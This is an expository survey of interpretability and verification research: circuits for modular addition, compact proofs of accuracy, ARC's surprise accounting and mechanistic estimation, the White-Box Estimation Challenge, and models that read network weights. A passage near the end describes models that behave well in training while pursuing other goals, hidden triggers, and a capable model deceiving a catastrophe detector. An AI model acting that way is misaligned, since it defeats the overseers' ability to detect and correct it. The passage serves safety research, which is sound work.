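A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, we currently have to trust it unless it also produces a proof that a simpler program can check. Some researchers have built verifiers that do this, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs from every entrant as a long-term goal.

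## Small networks whose algorithm has been worked out

A robustness certificate covers only inputs close to one particular input. Knowing which algorithm a classifier's weights implement helps to prove how accurate it is over all its inputs without checking each one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have worked out the algorithm for some small networks with exactly defined tasks, such as adding two numbers. They have turned some of these explanations into proofs of accuracy, but the parts of the weights they can't explain make the guarantees much weaker. They have not yet fully explained one network with only 432 parameters.

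### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network is a classifier with 113 labels and 12,769 possible inputs, and they trained it on 30% of those inputs. It soon memorized the training inputs but became accurate on the rest only after about 10,000 epochs, a delay known as grokking.

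The trained network places each number a on several circles, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is the number of times one goes around the circle while counting from 0 to 113. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and adds two angles with the identity

cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

and a similar one for the sine. People do much the same when they add three hours to 10 o'clock by turning the hand of a clock to 1. The network's score for each possible answer c is then a weighted sum of the terms

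cos(w(a + b − c))

for the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency would not be reliable, because some wrong answers score almost as well. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since 8 × 14 = 112 steps is almost a full turn. With all five terms weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only about 1.4.

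Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. If it is correct, the matrix that connects the hidden units to the scores should consist of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. These patterns accounted for all but 0.55% of the matrix's size. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten patterns from the hidden layer's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

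Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to track progress that test accuracy did not show. They measured how well the network would have done at each stage of training if it had used only those frequencies, and this measure began to improve well before the test loss fell. The algorithm formed between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, and test performance jumped only afterward, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. But they found the frequencies by studying the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

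### Different algorithms for the same task

Another network may learn the same task equally well using a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. The algorithm described above, which they call the Clock, requires multiplication. The attention layer can perform this by letting one input control how much weight another receives. When they fixed the attention weights at a constant value, the network learned a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

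The Pizza algorithm adds two numbers on a circle using the direction of their midpoint from the center. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies toward 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 6 and 10, which also add up to 4 on the clock, lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. All pairs that add up to 4 have midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, and every other sum has its own line. A single circle can't determine the sum of numbers on opposite sides, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the center, where all the lines cross. Using several circles compensates for this. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network was right on 32.8% of inputs with one circle and 91.4% with three.

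In the Pizza algorithm, each circle's score has an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is small when a and b are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Accuracy could not distinguish the algorithms because the complete networks made no errors. Stronger attention led networks to switch from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched only at higher attention strengths.

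Many networks used neither algorithm. Among transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Some others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. An explanation of one network therefore may not hold for another that performs the same task with the same accuracy.

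The two known algorithms may be more alike than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each group of hidden units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, such as the answers 8 apart at frequency 14, and the groups together identify the correct one.

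These accounts still left a gap, because they did not explain how the ReLU units compute what the algorithm needs. Zhong and colleagues had simply run that layer on every input and recorded the results. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that in Pizza networks the hidden units together approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c))

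where φ runs from −π to π. Each hidden unit contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, and the right-hand side is the required score, apart from the extra factor. From the weights, Yip and colleagues computed a limit on the error of this approximation that holds for all inputs, without running the layer on them. They found the same structure in another 150 transformers.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

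In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how networks work to guarantee their accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to check them all, which gave an average accuracy of 99.92%.

These networks have an attention layer but no ReLU units. The attention layer takes a weighted average over the four numbers, and a number's weight grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of one. A 40 therefore gets about 480 times as much weight as a 35. The network then copies whichever number dominates the average.

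A proof in this setting is a program that computes a number from the network's weights, together with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of steps the program takes. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most steps. A program that always outputs zero is also valid and takes very few steps, but its result is useless. Understanding the network makes it possible to write a program that takes fewer steps than checking every input and gives a more accurate result than zero.

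Suppose the input is 5, 20, 40, 10. Because attention takes a weighted average, the network must be right on this input if it is right on a set of simpler ones, such as 5, 5, 40, 10 and 20, 20, 40, 10. Each simpler input keeps the largest number and the last number, and contains at most one other value. The last number has a special role because the network gives its answer at that position. There are far fewer of these simpler inputs than possible inputs. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. They replace the matrix that determines the attention weights with a much simpler one and assume the worst case for the difference between the two.

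The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

Without the refinement, the proof has the same weakness as interval arithmetic, in that it doesn't account for two parts of the calculation sharing a number. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by first separating out what depends only on the shared number, which doubles the guarantee. They tried 102 proof strategies and tested the approach on 604 more networks, whose task was to find the largest number in lists of various lengths.

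Ordinary testing measures accuracy more precisely than these proofs do. Running one of the networks on 10,000 random inputs would estimate its accuracy with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, whereas a guarantee of 95.31% allows almost 60 times as many errors as the networks make. The proofs do offer certainty, and they also test the explanation. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention matrix was closer to the simplified version.

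In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of test to networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Two earlier papers had explained these networks differently, and both had missed structure in the weights that Wu and colleagues found. For rearrangements of five objects, their explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations. Their own explanation may be incomplete for the remaining 55%.

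### When small errors add up

Even a well-understood network has small irregularities in its weights that look like noise. If nobody knows how these combine, a proof has to cover the worst case. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an error of +1 or −1. If the signs are independent, the total will typically be about 10 in size, but if they might all match, a proof must allow for 100.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a one-layer network, where the matrix that determines attention is a product of several weight matrices. Simplifying the product caused only a small error. Simplifying each factor separately allowed a shorter proof, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors from separate factors cancel. If so, the problem will probably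 be worse in deeper networks.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded this work but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the difficulty to that of proving that each digit makes up a tenth of π's decimal digits. Nobody has proved this, but mathematicians expect it to be true because there is no known reason for any digit to be favored. ARC would like to reason about networks in the same way, by assuming that parts are unrelated unless someone has found a connection. This gives a mechanistic estimate, which may be wrong, instead of a guarantee. For the networks that find the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

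### Surprise accounting

Without a proof, it is harder to say when an explanation is complete. ARC proposes measuring this with surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, the coincidences the explanation relies on and the surprise that remains in the network's behavior once we know the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of them. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three of its four possible inputs. Noticing this adds one bit to the explanation, since the gate could have been an AND, and reduces the remaining surprise to 256·log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. One half of the circuit also computes the opposite of the other half. Checking this for all the gates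 brings the explanation to 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because a statement or its opposite is always true.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise does not exceed the amount of optimization used to select the network. For example, if training in effect picked the best of a million candidates, it would account for about 20 bits of surprise. But the count depends on which alternatives one considers. Noticing the OR gate would add more than one bit of surprise if the designer could have chosen from more than two kinds of gate.

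### The 432-parameter network

In January 2026, Jacob Hilton of ARC introduced *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a test of attempts to understand networks completely. ARC has mostly studied the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update their hidden units with the same weights at each step. The test inputs are random numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

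| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

With only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the second-largest is the smaller one. Two hidden units are enough to find it if they end up computing

ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

since only the unit for the larger number is then positive. The trained 10-parameter network does almost this. The difference between its two output scores has the form a₁x₁ − a₂x₂, where a₁ and a₂ are positive and depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. This tilts the decision boundary slightly and produces an error rate of about 1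 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

Estimating the error rate this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs, while the calculation takes a handful of operations. The explanation is about 40 bits long, with 22 of those bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the two regions. ARC thinks this length plausibly matches the amount of optimization in training and therefore counts the network as fully understood.

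The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights, and its estimate was roughly as efficient as random sampling.

Neither approach was enough for the 432-parameter network. ARC found that some of the network's hidden units track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one recent entry left out. When the omitted entry is the largest, the latter units give the second-largest, so they are clearly useful. But this explanation covers only five of the 16 hidden units. Most of the others have dense connections that ARC could not work out, and the errors in its approximations matter more for the more complex units. ARC has not been able to use this partial understanding to produce an estimate of the network's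 accuracy that is competitive with sampling. It would regard such an estimate as a major breakthrough and has posed finding one as an open challenge.

ARC used what it learned from this work to set the weights of a better network by hand for each of the three tasks. These networks reached accuracies of 100%, 99.99% and 99%, although the last has 22 hidden units instead of 16.

### Can explanation scale?

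Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The network that adds modulo 113 has more than 200,000 parameters, but a few waves describe most of what those parameters do. Nobody has found a comparably simple pattern in the 432-parameter network. ARC argues that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. People still reverse-engineer toy networks by hand, for instance in Bau Lab's monthly *Mech Interp Puzzles*.

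All these networks also perform tasks with exact rules. A program can compute the correct sum of any two numbers, so a proof can cover every input. No comparable rule determines which photographs show a cat, so a guarantee of accuracy on photographs would need some other definition of the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort and that larger models seem to require automation. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director responds to this kind of objection by arguing that people need not find the explanations themselves. The director reasons that mathematicians have usually managed to explain the surprising patterns they found by hand, so gradient descent might also be able to find explanations for the much more complex patterns it finds in neural networks. The director thinks this is less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10%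 chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Language models already do a growing share of ARC's technical work, and some can read simple facts directly from a small network's weights.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can do this kind of research when success is easy to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that AI agents found training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of misbehavior, as measured by public benchmarks. Explaining weights may be a good task for such agents, because a compact proof has a guaranteed accuracy and a length. A computer could use these to compare thousands of proposed explanations, and nobody would have to trust whoever wrote them.

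More labor would not remove every obstacle, though. If there is no short reason why a network's small errors cancel, an AI system can't find one either, and a proof would remain long or weak. Mechanistic estimates avoid this problem, but ARC has had more success with them for networks with random weights than for trained ones. ARC also expects to have to follow a network throughout training, because most cryptographers believe a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A member writes in an overview of ARC's research that the center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

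## Estimating average behavior without running the network

The weights of a single hidden unit can be enough to work out its average output. Suppose a ReLU unit has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs independently follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ then follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. ReLU replaces negative sums with 0, so the average output is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average to a standard error of 0.01 by running the unit on random inputs would take about 85,000 runs.

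ARC wants to make such mechanistic estimates for whole networks, with more accuracy than random sampling gives for the same amount of computation. It has succeeded for wide, fairly shallow networks with random weights. Trained networks, the ones whose rare failures matter, are much harder.

### The matching sampling principle

The average of N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of a single run. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well in about the same computing time, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every architecture would have an estimation algorithm, and every setting of its parameters would have "advice", a description of the network's structure at most about as long as the parameters. Given the weights and the advice, the algorithm would match sampling for every N.

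This version of the principle is trivial because the advice could contain the answer. ARC therefore adds a second input to the network, which selects a random question about it. The estimates must be accurate on average over these questions, and short advice can't list all the answers.

The word "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. Roughly, it means that the algorithm must not treat the inputs it has checked as representative of the rest. Suppose a network takes 30-bit inputs, a simple analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the algorithm checks. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm should return 100/2³⁰, which is almost 0, unless the network's structure gives a reason to expect the same output on other inputs.

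The argument for the principle is that large deviations from a simple estimate have causes. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If it arises because several gates share an input, the advice can include this fact. If instead only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, the advice can list the ten bits and the algorithm can check the combinations. With time to check only 512 of them, the algorithm would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC doesn't conjecture a large advantage in every case. ARC does expect one for highly structured networks, including trained ones.

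ARC also hoped to prove that some mechanistic estimate always beats sampling by at least a small, precisely defined amount. That would have given AI systems a formal target to search for, with no need to define "mechanistic". Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (December 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified with a computer proof checker. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires mechanistic estimates only to match sampling. The work had taken about a person-year, and Hilton and colleagues now consider it a mistake to have spent so much effort on a formal problem that AI would probably soon be able to solve.

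### Carrying summaries through the layers

For networks with several layers, ARC uses cumulant propagation, a method it introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how a distribution departs from one.

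The version that stops at second order is called covariance propagation, and it works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
2. At each weight matrix W, replace the list of means μ with Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ with WΣWᵀ.
3. At each ReLU layer, treat every unit's weighted sum as a bell curve and compute the mean and variance of its output. For each pair of units, multiply the covariance of their weighted sums by the probability that the first is on and by the probability that the second is on.
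4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer, whose means are the estimate.

Step 2 is exact, so only step 3 introduces new errors. Adding a second unit with weights 5 and 0 to the example shows how large they can be. Its average output is also 1.99, and both outputs have a variance of 8.52. The covariance of the two weighted sums is 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15. Each unit is on half the time, so step 3 estimates the covariance of their outputs as 15 × ½ × ½ = 3.75, but the true value is 4.49.

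Suppose that a unit in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first and applies ReLU. The estimated variance of the difference is 8.52 + 8.52 − 2 × 3.75 = 9.54, which gives an average output of 1.23. The true average is 0.89. Ignoring the covariance would have given 1.65, so tracking it helps, but even the exact covariance would give 1.13. The remaining error comes from assuming that the difference follows a bell curve, when it is exactly zero the 35% of the time that both units are off.

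These errors are much smaller in wide random networks. By the central limit theorem, a weighted sum of hundreds of weakly related outputs roughly follows a bell curve, and different units usually have small covariances. Tracking higher-order cumulants corrects most of the remaining error. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a network of width n and fixed depth, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K.

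This accuracy requires corrections for cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once. The covariance between two different units shrinks as the network gets wider, but a unit's covariance with itself (its variance) does not. When Wu and colleagues removed these corrections, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

### Results for random networks

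Running a network of width n once takes about n² operations per layer. Sampling therefore needs on the order of n²/ε² operations for a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can reach the same error with on the order of n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer. It does this by storing the higher-order cumulants in compressed form, because a full table of third-order cumulants has n³ entries.

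The proof assumes that the depth stays fixed, the hidden units compute polynomials, and the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution. It also requires ε² to be no larger than order 1/n², so it guarantees the saving only for fairly precise estimates. The accuracy is an average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network can be worse.

The experiments used ReLU units, which the proof does not cover. At width 256, the best versions needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling with two hidden layers. With four hidden layers, they typically needed 10 to 100 times less, and in some cases over 100 times less. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. At third order, doubling the depth would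 then multiply the error by eight, while sampling error does not grow with depth.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured by running time on a graphics processor, the method still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers but was often slower for deeper ones. A small share of the operations, which the researchers had written in plain Python, took most of the time. They expect better code to close much of this gap.

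Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a threshold, so the output was 1 when the last weighted sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output was therefore the probability of exceeding 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million. With the same computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than about one in 5,695. Part of the advantage comes from extrapolation, since estimating the first three cumulants from samples and extrapolating to the tail also beat plain sampling, though by less.

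One can also train a network on such an estimate, because it changes smoothly with the weights. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimizing the estimated difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. This may be because sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel, whereas a mechanistic estimate may be wrong in the same direction each time.

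ARC has also matched sampling on several other random problems, including random logic puzzles and the permanents of random matrices (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*). These problems have no learned parameters, so they require no advice.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these methods. Contestants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average output of each unit in the last layer within a fixed budget of operations. They could use any method, including sampling, but the organizers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

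In Phase 1, however, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and this depth favored sampling. By the conjectured formula, going from four layers to 32 at the same width multiplies the third-order method's error by 512.

Many strong entries replaced random inputs with a fixed set of points spread very evenly in all directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reported a score 4.2 times better than the random-sampling reference. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the entries written with the help of a language model, describes a proof that, for an idealized infinitely wide network, no other fixed set of up to 66,048 points with positive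 weights can improve on this design by more than about 0.02%. Larger gains would have to come from adapting the method to each network's weights, allowing negative weights, or more efficient computation.

Mechanistic methods also improved. One entry in the survey kept a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants and had 77% less error than third-order cumulant propagation, but still about eight times the error of the evenly spread points on the same networks. In another entry, the same team ran each network on fixed points and corrected the result with an approximate calculation of the first nine layers, which reduced the error by 17.6%.

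For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to help cumulant methods. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averaged the estimates from covariance propagation and sampling, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and reported about 25% less error than its baseline. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The evidence published so far comes mostly from Phase 1 and from contestants' own reports.

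The contest shows that sampling is hard to beat in deep random networks of moderate width. Because random weights have little structure to exploit, the contest does not test ARC's main hope that a mechanistic method will do much better when a network has such structure.

### Why trained networks are harder

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants carry most of the information, but training can make particular high-order ones important. For example, suppose a network contains three signals, each +1 or −1. The first two are independent coin flips, and the third is their product. All three are +1 a quarter of the time. Three independent coin flips would have the same means and covariances, but would all be +1 only an eighth of the time. The third-order cumulant distinguishes the two cases.

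A trained network could contain relations among ten signals at once, and a layer of 256 units has about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, far too many to track. An estimator would need advice, meaning extra information that identifies the few groups that matter. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes updating this advice at every training step, as structure forms. Random networks would be the base case of something like a proof by induction, and the update rule would be the inductive step. Nobody has found such a rule for ordinary networks.

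One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which amounts to compressing them. The compressed description must also be quick to use. ARC's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed are a short description that determines all its weights, but using that description requires repeating the training. ARC acknowledges that the compression idea probably doesn't work in its present form.

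The most developed case is a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC expects ordinary cumulant propagation to fail there. As advice, it proposes the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, which it believes an algorithm can learn alongside the weights. The average output then depends on an infinite sum over these coefficients. As of late 2025, ARC could approximate that sum only when the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input. Even a complete solution would not cover most trained classifiers, and ARC has yet to produce a competitive estimate for a trained network with only 432 parameters.

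Outside ARC, Henry (2026), in *The Weights Already Know*, trained 1,569 networks of the kind used in the contest so that researchers could compare trained weights with random ones. In 240 networks that had learned to separate C classes, the first layer always had C − 1 significant dimensions. Researchers can use this pattern to infer the number of classes from the weights, but not how often the network confuses them.

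Estimating a classifier's test error also requires a description of its inputs, because photographs don't follow a standard bell curve. Wu and colleagues cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who summarized each class of inputs by its own cumulants, mainly means and covariances, and used them to train small models on tasks such as MNIST. More generally, ARC would fit a model of the inputs to real examples, then analyze the network mechanistically under that model. The reasoning is that training may have shaped the network to look good to its developers, whereas natural data isn't shaped to fool anyone. ARC has spent little time on modeling the inputs.

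### Catching harmful behavior that no test triggers

ARC intends to use this method to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in testing. A second program, the detector, would label each output as catastrophic or not. ARC would then estimate the detector's average output from the weights of both programs and train the system to lower it. Ordinary training can't correct for a dangerous event that is absent from its samples. A mechanistic estimate might reflect how the event could happen, which would give training something to correct. ARC hopes that this would also catch a model that behaves well during training because it is pursuing some other goal.

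The safety case depends on beating sampling by a wide margin on trained networks, which the matching sampling principle doesn't guarantee. Suppose the true probability of catastrophe is one in a million and the budget is 10,000 runs. The principle then allows a typical error of about one in 100,000, which is ten times the probability itself, so an algorithm that always answered zero would satisfy the principle.

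The rare-event experiment offers only limited support for this. In a random network, crossing a high threshold is an extreme case of ordinary variation, and a few cumulants describe the distribution's tail fairly well. A hidden trigger in a trained model could depend on many specific conditions at once, as in the three-signal example, and low-order cumulants could miss it completely.

A good estimate would apply to the whole input distribution, an advantage over robustness certificates, which cover only small changes around one input. But it would not provide a guarantee, and a low probability of catastrophe under one distribution would not rule out failures under another. ARC plans to search for distributions that make catastrophe more likely and to train against those too. The detector must also recognize catastrophic outputs, and a sufficiently capable model might deceive it. ARC proposes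 flagging outputs that look safe for unusual reasons, but an ARC researcher writes that nobody has yet turned this into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

Even if all this worked, the finished weights might not be enough for an outside auditor. ARC expects to construct the advice during training, which might at worst double the compute required. ARC's formulation also doesn't require the estimation algorithm to check that the advice is true. This is reasonable for a developer who produces both the network and the advice, but a hospital or regulator that received them from someone else would have to trust the supplier or observe the training.

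## Models that read other networks' weights

Compact proofs and mechanistic estimates both require someone to work out how to get from a network's weights to the property of interest. Researchers can instead leave that step to a model. In weight-space learning, they train a model on thousands of networks with known properties so that it can predict those properties in new networks. In weight-space programming, they give the weights to a general-purpose language model and ask it to answer a question about the network or to change the network.

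Models trained to read weights can very accurately rank networks similar to those they were trained on, although running each network on a few inputs often works better. Language models answer questions about a network reliably when the answer depends only on its weights, but much less reliably when the answer depends on data they haven't seen.

### Learning to predict accuracy

In 2020, Eilertsen and colleagues trained models to infer details of a network's training, such as the dataset and optimizer, from its weights. The same year, Unterthiner and colleagues trained thousands of small networks with varied settings, measured the test accuracy of each, and fitted a second model, the reader, to predict that accuracy from the weights. They then tested the reader on networks they had held back.

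Even a simple model can predict a network's accuracy well from its weights. The simplest ones used by Unterthiner and colleagues use only summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean and variance of its weights. In a comparison by Sarangi and colleagues on small transformers that classify handwritten digits, this method's predictions had a Kendall correlation of 0.881 with true accuracy, so they ranked about 94% of pairs of transformers correctly.

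But such statistics don't record where each weight sits, so the reader would predict the same accuracy for Ahmed's CIFAR-10 classifier and its useless shuffled copy. The reader predicts accuracy well on ordinary collections of networks because they contain no shuffled ones.

A reader that sees every individual weight faces the problem of weight symmetries. If it treats the weights as one long list, it has to learn from examples that all the orderings of a hidden layer are equivalent. Newer readers have this built in. For a network with one hidden layer, the reader can apply the same function g to each unit's incoming weights w_j and outgoing weight a_j, and add up the results:

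g(w₁, a₁) + … + g(w_d, a_d)

The sum doesn't depend on the order of the units. To remove the effect of rescaling as well, one can divide each unit's incoming weights by their length and multiply its outgoing weight by that length. The unit with w = 2 and a = 3 and the equivalent unit with w = 200 and a = 0.03 then both have w = 1 and a = 6.

Deeper networks are harder to handle because reordering the units in one layer also rearranges the weights of the next. Several designs treat the network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as connections, so one model can process many architectures. Others also account for the sign changes of tanh units or the matrix symmetries of attention layers.

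### Why a good reader may fail on other networks

The networks in a collection usually share a dataset and label order, and are trained in similar ways. A model that reads their weights can rely on all of these similarities, and testing it on held-out networks won't detect this, because those networks share them too.

A classifier's test accuracy depends on the test inputs, which aren't available to a model that reads only the classifier's weights. From a collection of networks trained on one dataset, such a model can only learn what the weights of accurate networks look like for that dataset. If the same classifier is tested on different inputs, its accuracy can change, but the model's prediction stays the same. Label order causes a similar problem because the weights don't show which label each output stands for.

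Differences in training can even reverse a prediction. Suppose the networks in one collection differ mainly in training time. Longer training leads to larger weights and higher accuracy, so the reader learns to associate large weights with high accuracy. In another collection, every network is fully trained but the strength of weight decay varies. The networks with the largest weights had the least weight decay and may be the least accurate. If so, the reader would rank them backwards. Spectral predictors of test error have the same weakness.

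Unterthiner and colleagues found that their reader could rank networks by accuracy even when the networks' datasets and architectures were absent from its training data. But a good ranking in one collection may depend largely on easy pairs, such as a well-trained network and one that has barely started training. An engineer choosing between two finished classifiers whose accuracies differ by one percentage point would need to test the reader on similarly close pairs.

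### Running a network instead of reading it

A reader can avoid weight symmetries completely by running the network on a fixed set of inputs, called probes, and using only the outputs, because equivalent weights give the same outputs. A few outputs may provide too little information about the function, and Sarangi and colleagues work out when this is a problem.

Their main theorem, mentioned in the first section, is that if an analytic network has q parameters, its outputs on almost any 2q + 1 probes determine the whole function. Analytic networks are so smooth that their values in any small region determine them everywhere. Networks built on tanh are analytic, and so is the attention layer of a transformer.

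The proof considers pairs of networks, with 2q parameters in total per pair. For almost any choice of probe, the pairs that compute different functions but agree on that probe form a set with at least one dimension fewer than the set of all pairs that compute different functions. Each further probe removes another dimension, and after 2q + 1 probes no such pair remains. Sarangi and colleagues also show that the number of probes can't be reduced much in general, since with 2q − 2 or fewer, whole regions of probe choices fail to separate some pair.

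ReLU networks aren't analytic, and the spike in the first section showed why no finite set of probes identifies all of them.

Recording the values of the hidden units greatly reduces the number of probes needed for smooth networks. A tanh network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units, and ten outputs has 31,310 parameters, so the main theorem requires 62,621 probes. But tanh is invertible, so anyone who sees a unit's output can compute its weighted sum. Each probe therefore gives one linear equation for the unit's 100 incoming weights and its bias. With 101 probes, the 101 equations have a single solution for almost all networks and probes. The same number of probes works for every layer.

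Sarangi and colleagues used this idea to build a reader called HiddenProbe. It runs each network on a set of artificial inputs, learned during HiddenProbe's own training, and predicts the network's accuracy from the values of all the network's units. The table compares HiddenProbe with ProbeGen, an earlier reader that uses only the final outputs, and with the best weight-reading method in each comparison. The figures are Kendall correlations between predicted and true test accuracy.

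| Networks | Reads weights | Final outputs only | Outputs and hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.942 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.935 | 0.947 | 0.957 |
| House numbers | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10, similar architectures | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10, varied architectures | 0.885 | 0.932 | 0.940 |
| Transformers, MNIST digits | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.920 |
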